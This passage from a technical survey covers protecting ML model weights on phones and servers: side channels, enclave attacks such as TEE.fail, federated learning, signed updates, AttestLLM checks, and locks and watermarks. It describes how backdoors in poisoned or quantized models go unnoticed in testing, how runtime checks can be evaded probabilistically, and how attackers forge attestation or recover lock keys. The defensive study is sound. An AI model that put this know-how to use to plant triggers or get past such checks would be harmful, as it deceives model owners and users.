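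*Shuffling* adds less overhead. The chip performs the multiplications in a random order, so a given moment no longer corresponds to the same weight in every recording. If a filter has nine weights, the attacker's prediction is right for only about one recording in nine. In a simple model, the correlation falls to a ninth of its original value, and the attacker needs about 81 times as many recordings. The attacker can partly reduce this number by adding up the measurements from all nine moments. Researchers have also recovered the secret order from side-channel recordings, so a designer has to protect the shuffling as well as the weights.

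In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues suggest a simpler change for 16-bit convolutions, starting each running total with the bias. A chip normally starts at zero and adds the bias at the end. With the change, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, from up to four billion possible pairs, instead of guessing a single value from about 65,000. This wouldn't work on the 8-bit version they tested, because it stored biases in a different format from the running totals.

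A device could also change its weights regularly without changing its answers. Suppose a ReLU layer feeds into another linear layer:

h = ReLU(Wx + b), z = Vh + c.

The device chooses a random order for the neurons, written as a permutation matrix *P*, and a random positive scale for each neuron, written as a diagonal matrix *D*. It then replaces the weights and biases with

W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹.

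Because ReLU only sets negative numbers to zero, reordering its inputs or multiplying them by positive numbers has the same effect on its outputs. The new hidden values are therefore h′ = DPh, and the next layer reverses the change:

V′h′ + c = VPᵀD⁻¹DPh + c = Vh + c.

For example, suppose two neurons output 4 and 1, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 5 to get 8 + 5 = 13. The device could swap the neurons and scale them so that they output 10 and 8. The next layer would then use weights of 0.5 and 1 to get 5 + 8 = 13.

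Developers can use changes like these to disguise a model file, but here the purpose is to make recordings harder to average. The device could choose a new order and new scales each time it starts, or even for every input. Oesch and colleagues trace the idea to a 2024 patent application and list several limits:

- It does not hide whether a value is positive, negative or zero, or how many neurons are active.
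- An attacker can collect many recordings between changes if the device makes them only at startup. Changing the weights for every input takes more time and memory.
- The scaling step does not work with activation functions such as GELU and sigmoid, and networks with shortcuts between layers need matching changes in several places.
- Rounding can change the answers slightly, especially in quantized models.

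Using only powers of two as scales would reduce the rounding errors, but it would leave most of each floating-point number's digits unchanged and so hide less. As with a disguised model file, an attacker who recovered the changed weights could use them as they are. Nobody has yet shown that this method adds much to masking and shuffling.

### Causing mistakes

A processor makes errors if it runs too fast for its voltage. These errors can expose secrets. For instance, comparing a correct encrypted message with a faulty one can reveal information about the key. A well-timed error can also make a device skip a security check.

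In 2017 Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo used this effect in CLKSCREW. They controlled the speed and voltage of a phone's processor through the phone's own power-management software, extracted a key from TrustZone, and made TrustZone accept code they had signed themselves. In the 2020 Plundervolt attack, Murdock and colleagues used software to lower the voltage of Intel processors. This caused errors inside SGX enclaves that let them recover keys.

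Both attacks are old, and neither shows that a current phone or server has the same flaw. A manufacturer can stop this kind of attack by preventing software from choosing unsafe settings, but a person who holds the device can interfere with its power supply directly. Faults can also expose a model itself. Fillo and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers used faults to recover the last layer of a network exactly.

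Some FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits, monitor their own voltage and temperature for signs of tampering and erase their keys if the readings look abnormal. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker could trigger this erasure deliberately to disable a satellite or a heart monitor. A false alarm in the skin-cancer app would be less serious, since the phone could download the model again, but a hospital might not accept a server that erased its model whenever the power fluctuated.

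### Watching a server's memory

Server enclaves encrypt their data before sending it from the processor to the memory modules. To protect up to a terabyte of memory at reasonable speed, Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, which turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted block every time. Someone who can't decrypt the blocks can still notice when one repeats. If an address only ever holds "yes" or "no", learning what one of its encrypted blocks means reveals all the others.

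In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this weakness against servers with DDR5, the current standard for server memory. They placed a device called an interposer between a memory module and the motherboard to record the encrypted traffic. The equipment, mostly secondhand, cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner normally has.

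The researchers mainly targeted the keys that Intel processors use to prove they are genuine. When a processor signs a message, it uses a few bits of its secret key at a time to choose entries from a table. The researchers could work out the key from a single signature by recognizing the encrypted entries. They did this on a server that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date.

The same trick would be a poor way to read a model's weights directly, because each encrypted block can hold eight 16-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list.

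An attacker with the stolen key, however, can sign a false statement that an ordinary computer is running approved software in an enclave, so they don't need to read the weights from memory. The team also presented a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. They passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing checks while running their programs with no enclave protection. If a model owner's key-release service accepted the same evidence, it would send the decryption key to a machine where the attacker could read everything.

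This result doesn't mean the team broke into the GPU or extracted NVIDIA's signing key. They tested two applications built on dstack, a tool for running software in enclaves, and did not test the commercial services that put Gemini or Claude on customers' premises. A service that checked more than these attestations might have refused the forged evidence.

Protecting the attestation key alone would not be enough either. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a private key directly from an application's SGX enclave and signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD server. An attacker might be able to steal a model's decryption key in a similar way after a genuine enclave has received it.

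Two other attacks from 2025 targeted the older DDR4 memory:

| Attack | Memory | How it works | Reported equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---:|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records repeated encrypted blocks | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory requests to read and change enclave data | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records repeated encrypted blocks | Under $1,000 |

The Battering RAM price comes from KU Leuven, where some of the attack's researchers work. Intel (2025) recommends an optional integrity check on its newer server processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The check tests for altered data, so it wouldn't stop someone from recording the traffic without changing it.

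TEE.fail affects servers with 4th- and 5th-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6 or AMD Zen 5 processors. We can infer little from it about phones, because manufacturers usually solder a phone's memory in place, often directly on top of the processor, which leaves no slot for an interposer. But TrustZone doesn't encrypt its memory by default, so anyone who tapped the connection between memory and processor might be able to read the weights without having to recognize encrypted blocks. The lack of a published phone attack therefore doesn't prove that phones are safe.

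### What "out of scope" means on a customer's premises

AMD and Intel both exclude these attacks from what they promise to protect against. AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel takes the same position (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025) and has told the researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

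Intel says it stated this limit in 2021, and the position is reasonable for a large cloud data centre. An attacker there would have to get past guards, cameras and locked doors, then open a running server without anyone noticing. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by someone at a company that relies on enclaves, describes this protection as substantial.

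The case for excluding physical attacks is much less convincing when the customer is the adversary. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." If a hospital runs the skin-cancer model on its own server, its administrators may control the operating system and have as much time as they like with the memory modules. NVIDIA's reference design for proprietary models on customers' servers also excludes physical attacks. The model's maker therefore can't cite these companies' security claims as evidence that the weights are safe from the hospital.

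Attestation doesn't solve this problem, because it identifies the processor and its software but not who has the machine. *Physical integrity* points out that anyone can download the firmware Google publishes for its protected virtual machines and run it in a basement. The resulting Intel attestation would look the same as one from Google's data centre.

Intel has proposed letting a server's operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. A model owner could then accept only machines run by companies it trusts. Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter check, which would accept only processors on a list of individual chips in places known to be secure. Either check would stop a customer from using a key extracted from a cheap secondhand server to impersonate a machine in a trusted data centre.

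Neither check would be enough for the server in the hospital, because the hospital could attack the approved processor. The maker of the skin-cancer model would also need to control physical access to the server, perhaps by keeping it in a locked cabinet that only the maker's staff can open and withholding new keys if someone breaks the seal. If the hospital won't agree to that, the maker should assume that a determined administrator could obtain the weights.

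## Who controls training, inference and logs?

Even a perfect enclave would not protect the skin-cancer model from adversaries with inside access, who could include the engineers who train it, the people who sign the app's updates, and anyone who steals their passwords. Oesch and colleagues describe how hackers reached 150,000 live cameras in 2021 because Verkada, whose cameras run AI, had neglected basic precautions such as unique and complex passwords.

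The table shows what each party could copy, alter or conceal if it were dishonest or if someone had broken into its systems.

| Party | Training | Inference | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Copy the weights before release, plant a backdoor, or hide what data it used | Sign an altered model, or hide from users what the model does | Collect more than it admits, or erase evidence of an employee's theft |
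| Device maker or app developer | Copy a model it receives for fine-tuning, or start from a poisoned backbone | Change the software that runs the model so that it leaks the weights | Under-report how often customers use a licensed model |
| Chip vendor | Little, unless the training runs in its enclaves | Sign false evidence that a machine is secure, or hide a flaw in the enclave | Change the firmware that counts usage |
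| Device owner | Copy the weights if invited to help train the model, or send in false updates | Copy anything readable outside the enclave, swap the model, or reinstall an old version | Delete, rewind or withhold records on the device |

The device owner is usually an outside adversary, but a model owner who asks customers to help train a model brings them inside the trust boundary.

### Before the model is released

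In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Tucker (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that the company fired the engineer and had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The charge concerns conversations, but an employee may also be able to reach a company's models. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) want AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly.

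A company could train its model on confidential GPUs, which slowed training by 10–13% in the tests described earlier. This would hide the weights from the server administrators. But the engineers who write the training program could still have it save a readable copy of the weights, so the company would need a second person to approve the program before the enclave received the data.

An attacker outside the company can also interfere with training by publishing a poisoned backbone. Suppose the skin-cancer app's backbone contains a backdoor that makes the model label a mole "benign" whenever a small blue sticker appears beside it. The app's maker might fine-tune the model, test it on thousands of ordinary photographs and notice nothing wrong.

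Some backdoors become active only after quantization, according to Huang and colleagues. As a toy example, suppose a neuron adds two weights, 1.6 and −1.4, and triggers the backdoor if the total exceeds 0.5. At full precision the total is 0.2, so the backdoor stays off. Rounding changes the weights to 2 and −1, which raises the total to 1 and triggers the backdoor. The maker therefore has to test both the model it trained and the quantized model it will ship.

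An enclave would protect a model with a backdoor just as well as a clean one. The model would also pass signature checks, because the real company signed it. Oesch and colleagues conclude that testing the model's behavior is then the main way to detect the backdoor. A company can send devices test inputs with known answers, but no finite set of tests can rule out a trigger that nobody tried.

### Training on other people's devices

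A phone can also continue training a model on its owner's data, for example to recognize the moles that one person photographs regularly. Huang and colleagues point out that this exposes the user's data, the changes to the weights, and the gradients, which the training program uses to work out how to change each weight. They found that researchers working on phone AI had not explored the security of such training.

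Gradients can reveal the data that produced them. If a neuron computes *z* = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + *b* and *e* is the gradient of the error with respect to *z*, the gradients for the weights are *ex*₁ and *ex*₂, and the gradient for the bias is *e*. If the input is (3, 5) and *e* is 2, the gradients are 6, 10 and 2, and dividing the first two by the third gives back the input. This calculation works on a single example, but mixing many examples together makes the inputs harder to recover.

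Federated learning extends this kind of training to many devices or organizations. Suppose the maker of the skin-cancer app wants to learn from several hospitals that won't share their photographs. The training goes in rounds:

1. The maker's server sends every participating hospital the current weights.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own photographs and returns the changes.
3. The server averages the changes, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more data, and adds them to the model.

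If hospital *k* has *nₖ* of the *n* photographs and returns the changes ΔWₖ, the new weights are

W_new = W_old + Σ (nₖ/n) ΔWₖ.

The photographs stay in the hospitals, and the app's maker sends the weights there. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a similar example of an internet company and several hospitals in *Enhancing Model Privacy in Federated Learning with Random Masking and Quantization*, and warn that the standard method shares all the weights in every round. A dishonest hospital that takes part until the end has nearly the finished model without breaking any protection. *FuSeFL* (2025) notes that typical systems share the model this way even though it may be valuable and some participants may be untrustworthy.

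### What encryption and enclaves change

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's changes from the server. Suppose two hospitals want to report changes of 2 and 4 to a weight. They secretly agree on a random number, 7, which one adds and the other subtracts. The server receives 9 and −3, which add up to the correct total, 6, without revealing either hospital's change. The server still sends every hospital the updated weights, so secure aggregation doesn't stop a hospital from copying the model.

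It doesn't fully protect the hospitals from one another either. If there are only two, each can subtract its own contribution from the total to find the other's. If there are more, *HE-OFT* (2026) warns that all but one can pool their contributions to work out what the last one sent. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), the usual protocols also can't check that participants' updates are well formed.

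Encrypting model updates can still leave them exposed to other participants. *Federated Learning* (2025) describes a system in which the server combines encrypted updates but cannot read them or the resulting weights. However, the participants share a decryption key, so one dishonest participant could use it to expose an honest participant's update.

Hiding the weights from the hospitals requires enclaves on their machines. The server sends the weights only after attestation, as it would with a finished model. *SecFL* (2021) does this with Intel SGX and also runs the central server's part in an enclave. A dishonest hospital could still train on false data, because the program in the enclave can't check whether a photograph is genuine.

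*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* cast doubt on whether phones' enclaves were common or powerful enough for training. TZ-LLM has since shown that an enclave can run a large language model on phone-like hardware. Training usually needs much more memory, though, because the device must also store gradients and intermediate results. If the private part of the model is small, like a set of LoRA weights, the device needs gradients only for that part.

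Xu and colleagues propose FedQSN, a less demanding compromise. The server sends each participant a proxy, a damaged version of the model with some columns of weights removed and the rest rounded to a few bits. It hides some columns from everyone and others only from particular participants in a given round. After training, the server restores the missing columns from its own copy.

Averaged across four text-generation datasets, the finished model scored 33.9 on BLEU, a measure of how closely text matches a reference, compared with 35.0 for ordinary federated learning. The proxy scored 25.2, so participants still received a model with about three quarters of the finished model's score. The paper gives proxy scores of both 24.7 and 46.4 for what appear to be identical settings on one dataset, which makes the strength of the protection hard to judge. A hospital could also train the proxy further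 on its own labelled data.

*HE-OFT* avoids releasing the combined model. Each participant fine-tunes a small addition to a public backbone and sends it once, encrypted. The server combines the additions and answers queries, and decryption requires a minimum number of participants to cooperate. *PriFFT* (2025) also aims to hide both the updates and the model, by splitting the numbers into secret shares. This takes a lot of communication and computation, which *PriFFT* tries to reduce.

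| Method | What the server can read | What participants can read |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | Every update and the weights | The current weights |
| Secure aggregation | The combined update and the weights | The current weights |
| FedQSN | The whole model | A damaged version of the weights |
| Training in enclaves on both sides | Only what the enclaves release | Only what the enclaves release |
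| *HE-OFT* | Encrypted contributions | Their own contributions and the answers to their queries |

The protection may also end when training ends. According to *When Federated Learning meets Watermarking* (2023), the server can send the final model to all the participants to run themselves. Unless that model also runs in an enclave, a hospital that couldn't read the weights during training can copy them afterwards. Keeping the final model on a server, as in *HE-OFT*, avoids this, but the hospitals then need a connection to use it.

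### Who can send out an update?

Once the app is on people's phones, its maker must be able to replace the model without letting anyone else do so. With signed updates, the maker signs each release with a private key, and the phone checks the signature with the matching public key.

The signature should cover more than the weights. Oesch and colleagues recommend a manifest that lists the approved model, the software that prepares its inputs, the program that runs it, the accelerator's settings and the allowed versions. Otherwise, an attacker could change how the app processes colors without changing the model, which might make the app miss a melanoma.

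A signature shows who made an update but not whether it is the latest one, so a phone's owner may be able to reinstall a flawed older version. To prevent this rollback, the phone stores the lowest acceptable version number where its owner can't change it, and raises that minimum after installing an important fix. If the minimum is already 3 and version 3 is faulty, the maker can't send version 2 again and has to release a corrected program with a higher number.

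Someone who steals the signing key can sign a version 4 that decrypts the model and saves the weights to a file, and phones will accept it as genuine. If the server that releases the model's decryption key sends it to any program with the maker's signature, the thief gets the weights. If the server sends the key only to programs whose exact measurements are on a list, the thief must also change the list. The maker should therefore put different people in charge of the signing key and the list.

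That separation wouldn't help if the enclave had already stored the model's key and gave it to any newer program with a valid signature. Model owners should check for this, because an enclave designed for convenient updates might work that way.

Oesch and colleagues also recommend that each device have its own credentials and that no device in the field be able to sign releases for the others. That way, an attacker who captures one drone can't send a malicious model to the whole fleet. After a theft, the owner can cancel keys and block future updates but can't retrieve copied weights. A device that stays offline may not receive notice that a key has been cancelled.

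### AttestLLM

Checking the model at installation doesn't prove that the device is still using it later. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps checking while a language model runs. The system is meant to protect a device manufacturer that has tuned its hardware and a language model to work together. Someone in the supply chain, such as a reseller, might replace that model with an unauthorized one. The design assumes that this adversary can't control the enclave and that the operating system is trustworthy.

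Before shipping the device, the manufacturer makes small changes to each layer so that the layer produces a secret pattern of bits, a watermark, in response to certain stored inputs. If *M* is the original layer, *M*′ the changed one, *a* a stored input, *P* a secret matrix that turns the layer's output into a pattern, and *B* the desired pattern, the manufacturer minimizes

|P(M′(a)) − B| + α‖M′ − M‖².

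Minimizing the first term produces the right pattern, and minimizing the second keeps the weights close to the originals. AttestLLM puts fewer bits in the layers that produce the largest values, because changes there are more likely to harm the model. It adjusts the weights before and after quantization, since rounding can disturb the pattern.

On the device, the language model runs outside the enclave. After every 100 tokens, by default, the following happens:

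1. The enclave picks a few layers at random and gets a copy of their weights.
2. It decrypts the stored inputs, runs them through those layers and compares the results with the secret patterns.
3. If every bit matches, the model continues. If any bit is wrong, or no reply arrives in time, the system stops the model.

A reseller might try to show the enclave the approved model while running another. To prevent this, a hypervisor monitors the memory that holds the running model and blocks it if anyone changes its contents.

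The team tested six models with about 1 to 15 billion parameters, in 4-bit and 8-bit versions. The checks passed every watermarked layer and failed every unmarked one. They added 8–9% to the time per token and about 7% to energy use. Running the models piece by piece inside the enclave added 473% to the time for the 4-bit models and 626% for the 8-bit ones. The watermarks had almost no effect on answer quality.

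Because each check covers only a few layers, a reseller who changes part of the model might get away with it for a while. If the model has *n* layers, the reseller changes *t* of them, and each check tests *k*, the chance of passing *r* checks is

[C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)]ʳ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* layers from *n*. For a model with 36 layers, of which the reseller has changed four, a check of four layers misses the change 61% of the time. After ten checks, or 1,000 tokens, the chance of escaping detection is about 0.7%. A reseller who changed only one layer would still have a 31% chance after 1,000 tokens, but less than 0.3% after 5,000. Replacing the whole model should fail at the first check.

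AttestLLM does not keep the weights secret. The model sits in ordinary memory, so it could be copied by a phone owner who controls the operating system, whom the threat model excludes. The system also restricts honest owners. In one test, fine-tuning four layers of a model made all four fail the check, so an owner who fine-tuned the model for their own use would probably trigger the same response as a dishonest reseller.

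### Counting queries on someone else's machine

Model owners have several reasons to want a record of how people use their models. An unusual series of queries may be a sign of an attack, and SODA looks for such series. Records of which customer received which copy can help to trace a leak. Usage counts also let a model owner charge by the query, as cloud services do. *TinyMLOps* (2022) cites Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 face detection requests, and suggests that customers could prepay for a set number of queries to a model on their own device.

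Licence records can also expose dishonest app developers. Sun and colleagues studied Android apps and found 60 cases of different companies reusing model licences. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using enclaves to prevent anyone from transferring licensed weights from one device to another. This would limit the number of devices that use a licence but not the number of queries on each.

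As with query limits, the device owner can delete, edit or rewind any records that the app keeps in an ordinary file.

*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) puts a query counter inside the enclave with the model. The model owner sets a limit, and the enclave counts each query and returns an error when the count passes the limit. Between uses, the enclave seals the count by encrypting it with a key that only the same enclave on the same processor can recover. The device owner can store the sealed file but can't read or change it.

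Sealing the file doesn't stop a customer from replacing it with an older copy. If a customer buys 1,000 queries and restores the first sealed file after using them, the enclave will start counting again from zero. Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest hardware counters as one solution. If the chip has a counter that can only go up, the enclave can compare it with the count in the file and detect that a file showing zero is old when the chip shows 1,000.

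A chip vendor could build the limit into the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes this as a way for governments to control who uses advanced AI chips. The firmware checks that a licence matches the chip's device ID, adds the licensed allowance to a meter, and reduces the meter as the chip's clock ticks. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence. The design measures how long someone uses the chip, so it can't distinguish diagnosing moles from training a surrogate.

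To keep a full log instead of a single count, an enclave can link the records together:

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ).

Each value depends on all the records before it, so deleting or changing one alters every later value. If the enclave signs the latest value together with the number of records, the model owner can also detect records missing from the end. The device owner can still refuse to send the log. To limit this, the enclave could stop after, say, 200 answers until it receives a signed receipt from the model owner's server. The skin-cancer app would then work offline for weeks for an ordinary user, while someone collecting thousands of answers would have to connect to the server repeatedly.

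The model owner's logs need similar protection. An administrator who can release a decryption key and also erase the record of doing so could steal the model without leaving evidence. The owner should send copies of those records to a system that the administrator doesn't control.

### What the records reveal about the user

People may choose an on-device model because they don't want a company to know what they ask it. They would lose that privacy if a mole-checking app sent the company a log of their photographs. Even a count of checks reveals something, since a person who suddenly checks thirty moles in a week may be worried about their health.

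An enclave can reduce the data that leaves the phone, because it could examine the queries itself and report only how many there were and whether they looked suspicious. Hanzlik and colleagues ran an existing detector of model-stealing queries inside their enclave and found it added negligible overhead.

They also suggest that customers could pay for each query by sending the model owner a hash of the input photograph, which the owner signs to authorize one answer. The owner can't reconstruct the photograph from the hash. But it could recognize when a customer submits the same file twice, and anyone who already had a particular photograph could hash it and check for a match among the hashes the owner had received. Adding a new secret random number to each photograph before hashing it would prevent both.

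Secure aggregation could let many phones report their combined usage without revealing any individual phone's usage. This would be enough to bill a chain of clinics, but the model owner could no longer tell which phone had made thousands of queries. Catching an attacker who spreads queries across several phones requires even more detailed records, because someone has to compare what each phone submitted. An independent organization could hold those records and identify only suspicious accounts to the model owner, but users would then have to trust that organization as well.

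### The case against hiding the computation

Critics can reasonably object that hiding a program from a phone's owner also hides it from anyone who might check it on the owner's behalf. Outsiders found ways to fool NeuralHash and SafetyCore, and showed that Apple's software would accept altered weights, because they could study those models directly. If the skin-cancer model ran in an enclave, it would be harder for researchers to find a backdoor or work out why the model did badly on dark skin.

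Researchers could still submit photographs and compare the results for different groups of patients. This would often reveal more about the model's errors than reading millions of weights, and it would require no access inside the enclave. But a researcher who submits thousands of varied photographs looks much like someone training a surrogate model. A strict query limit would stop both, so the maker would have to exempt approved researchers, and it could refuse those it expected to be critical.

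MLCapsule lets users check that the program keeps their photographs on the device, without letting them copy the model. Users can inspect all the code in the enclave before they start it, including any commands that contact the model owner. The weights arrive later, encrypted, and stay hidden. Hanzlik and colleagues mention that a model owner could also hide the code to keep the architecture secret, but users would then lose the ability to inspect it, which makes the design attractive to them.

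Most people can't read the code, so the app's maker could publish it for independent researchers to compile and calculate its measurement. A user's phone would then compare the published measurement with the enclave's attestation. This attestation would serve the user, whereas most designs described earlier send it only to the model owner. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a similar check in the other direction, in which people who contribute data verify the program on a company's server, which requires them to know and trust the exact code.

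Published code still doesn't show how the model reaches its answers, so the maker could hire an outside auditor to test the weights privately. The auditor would publish a report and a hash of the exact quantized weights they tested, and the enclave would attest that it was running those weights. The auditor would become another insider who could leak the model. To reduce that risk, they could run their tests inside an enclave that released only the results. Each update would need a new audit, or at least a clear notice that nobody had audited it yet.

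This kind of audit is more complicated if each phone has a slightly different copy of the model, either to help trace leaks or to make side-channel attacks harder. A single published hash can't match every copy. Oesch and colleagues face the same problem with weights that a device keeps rearranging, and suggest approving both the original model and the program that transforms it. An auditor could do the same, but would need to check that the program doesn't change the diagnoses.

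## What can the owner do once a model has been copied?

Suppose someone has copied the skin-cancer model despite its maker's precautions. The maker can't get the copy back, but may have prepared for the theft by making the model work only on certain hardware, hiding a mark in it, or giving different phones different models.

How much these measures help depends on what the attacker has. Oesch and colleagues distinguish three cases. An attacker who copies a locked model can only run it as it is, while one who recovers usable weights can also edit and retrain them. An attacker who can only query the device can still train a surrogate model.

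| Measure | Attacker runs the copied file | Attacker has usable weights | Attacker trained a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware lock | Answers are poor if the lock is strong enough | Attacker is already past the lock | No effect |
| Mark in the weights | Owner can recognize the copy by reading its weights | Attacker can try to scramble the mark | Surrogate has no mark |
| Mark in the responses | Owner can recognize the copy by querying it | Attacker can try to train the mark away | Mark may carry over |
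| Different models on different phones | Copy still works | Copy still works, but helps less in attacking other phones | Surrogate still works, but helps less in attacking other phones |

### Locking a model to its hardware

A model owner can publish a model's weights and still try to control who uses them. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, proposed doing this with a secret key inside each customer's chip. Their scheme is called HPNN, for Hardware Protected Neural Network. Each bit of the key, *K*, belongs to one neuron and decides whether the chip flips the sign of that neuron's weighted sum:

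z = (−1)ᴷ (w·x + b).

The owner trains the model with the flips in place, so the published weights are meant to work properly only with the right key. In tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, unauthorized use reduced accuracy by 73–80%. They also report that HPNN withstood an attacker's attempt to repair the model by fine-tuning it.

A published model has a single key, so every customer's chip must hold that key. An attacker who learns it from one chip can unlock every copy.

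*Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), shows how to find the key without reading it from the chip. The attacker has the locked weights and one working device that returns output scores. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − 6 and passes on only positive results. The attacker can read the 2 and the 6 from the weights, so they know the neuron switches on or off at x = 3. They then run the device with x = 2.9, 3 and 3.1. If the output changes between 3 and 3.1, the neuron is active above 3 and its key bit is 0. If the output changes between 2.9 and 3 instead, the chip has flipped the sign and the bit is 1.

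Attackers who recover a whole network from its outputs must also find each neuron's sign, but this is much easier here because the attacker already has all the weights.

In a real network, the attacker works through the layers in order. For each locked neuron, they look for a small change to the input that affects that neuron and no other in its layer. If no such change exists, often because an earlier layer has too few active neurons, the attacker replaces the unknown bits with adjustable numbers between −1 and 1 and trains only those numbers until the model's outputs match the device's. To check the result, they predict where the neurons in the next layer should switch and test whether the device's output changes slope there. If it doesn't, they flip the least certain bits and try again.

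The attack recovered every bit of the key in all 12 tests, using between 156 and 122,744 queries. The slowest test took less than two hours. The table shows the longest key the team tried on each network.

| Network | Key length | Accuracy with the right key | Average accuracy with wrong keys | Queries to find the key |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small fully connected network | 128 bits | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 |
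| LeNet | 128 bits | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 |
| ResNet-18 | 196 bits | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 |
| Vision transformer | 196 bits | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 |

A random wrong key lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in each of the two larger models, so a thief would hardly need the right one. The lock covered at most 196 neurons in these networks, and locking many more would probably make a wrong key lower accuracy further. But a longer key wouldn't stop an attack that finds the bits one layer at a time. Li and colleagues argue that their attack also works against variants of the lock that use other arithmetic operations or lock individual weights. They suggest building the key into the accelerator's computing units, so that each bit affects more of the calculation, but leave that design to future work.

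The attack needs the device's scores, so an app that shows only labels would make it harder. But a phone owner who controls the operating system might be able to read the scores before the app turns them into a label.

### Hiding a few important weights

NNSplitter, one of the weight disguises that later attacks broke, is also a kind of lock. The phone stores a damaged model, and the enclave holds the information needed to correct the damage. Zhou and colleagues changed only 275 of the roughly 11 million weights in a ResNet-18 model, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. When they changed 275 randomly chosen weights instead, accuracy was still 91%.

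NNSplitter chooses which weights to change by trial and error. A small controller network picks filters, the system changes some of their weights, and the controller learns from how far accuracy falls. The system changes only weights whose original values were almost identical, so the enclave can replace all the changed weights with one shared value. For 300 changed weights, the enclave stores 300 positions and one value. The changed weights stay within the model's normal range, so an attacker can't find them just by looking for unusually large values.

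Zhou and colleagues also tested an attacker who retrains the damaged model. With 10% of the original training data, the attacker raised a VGG-11 model's accuracy from 11% to 49%, compared with 92% for the original model. Spreading the changes across many layers made the damage harder to undo. When the team changed only the first layer, accuracy also collapsed, but retraining largely restored it.

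An attacker who retrained a stolen model without first locating the changed weights reached 49% accuracy, which would make the model nearly worthless. Attackers who have the public backbone can do much better, as the Collapse attack showed. SCCH (2024), an Austrian research centre that works on copy protection for industrial machines, also calls fine-tuning a major threat to partially encrypted models.

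Some hardware locks let a manufacturer control which models its devices run. Chen, Fu and colleagues designed DeepAttest, in which protected hardware runs only models that carry that device's own fingerprint. This doesn't by itself stop a thief from taking a model off the device and running it on an ordinary computer.

None of these locks affects a surrogate, because the licensed phone still has to give its owner correct answers.

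### Marks in the weights and in the responses

A watermark can help the owner show where a stolen model came from, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the model. Oesch and colleagues cite two early methods. In 2017 Uchida and colleagues embedded ownership information in a model's weights, and in 2018 Adi and colleagues trained a model to respond in a distinctive way to secret inputs.

The owner can read a mark in the weights by multiplying each weight by a secret number and adding the results. Suppose three of the weights are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, and the secret numbers are 1, −1 and −1. The total is 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is positive and stands for a 1. With the secret numbers −1, 1 and 1, the total is −0.2, which is negative and stands for a 0. During training, the owner adjusts the weights slightly until these totals give the chosen message. AttestLLM uses a related kind of mark to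 check which model a device is running.

The owner can't read this mark without access to the suspect's weights, which a thief can make difficult by encrypting the stolen model. The thief could also reorder and rescale the neurons without changing the model's answers. The owner would then have to match the neurons to the originals before reading the mark. A surrogate has entirely different weights, so it won't contain the mark.

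If the mark is in the model's responses, the owner can check for it by using the suspect app. The maker of the skin-cancer app might train its model to answer "vascular lesion" for any photograph that has a certain small pattern in the corner. If a rival's app does the same for most such photographs, the rival probably copied the model. The owner could not detect a thief who uses the model privately this way, because the owner would have nothing to query.

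### Marking apps that are already on sale

Most app developers don't watermark their models, and many lack the expertise. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, propose that app stores do it for them. The difficulty is that the model in a finished Android app is in a format meant only for running it, with no support for further training. THEMIS gets around this in four steps:

1. It unpacks the app and extracts the model. If the model is encrypted, it captures the decrypted version from memory as the app runs.
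2. It uses the file format's published specification to rebuild the model in a form that it can edit.
3. It calculates new weights for one layer, usually the last, so that photographs with a secret pattern get a chosen wrong label.
4. It puts the marked model back and rebuilds the app.

The third step uses algebra instead of training. The last layer multiplies its inputs *X* by weights *W* and adds biases *b* to produce a score for each label. THEMIS runs a set of photographs with the secret pattern through the model and records *X* and the scores. It then swaps two scores for each photograph, so that the chosen wrong label gets the highest one. If *Y*′ stands for the swapped scores, the new weights are

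W′ = X⁺(Y′ − b),

where *X*⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of *X*, which gives the closest fit when no exact solution exists.

The team tested this on three common image networks, each trained on four datasets of clothing, everyday objects, traffic signs and house numbers. An app store doesn't normally have the developer's training data, so the team also tried marking the models with little or no real data. When they had none, they made substitutes from a public collection of AI-generated pictures.

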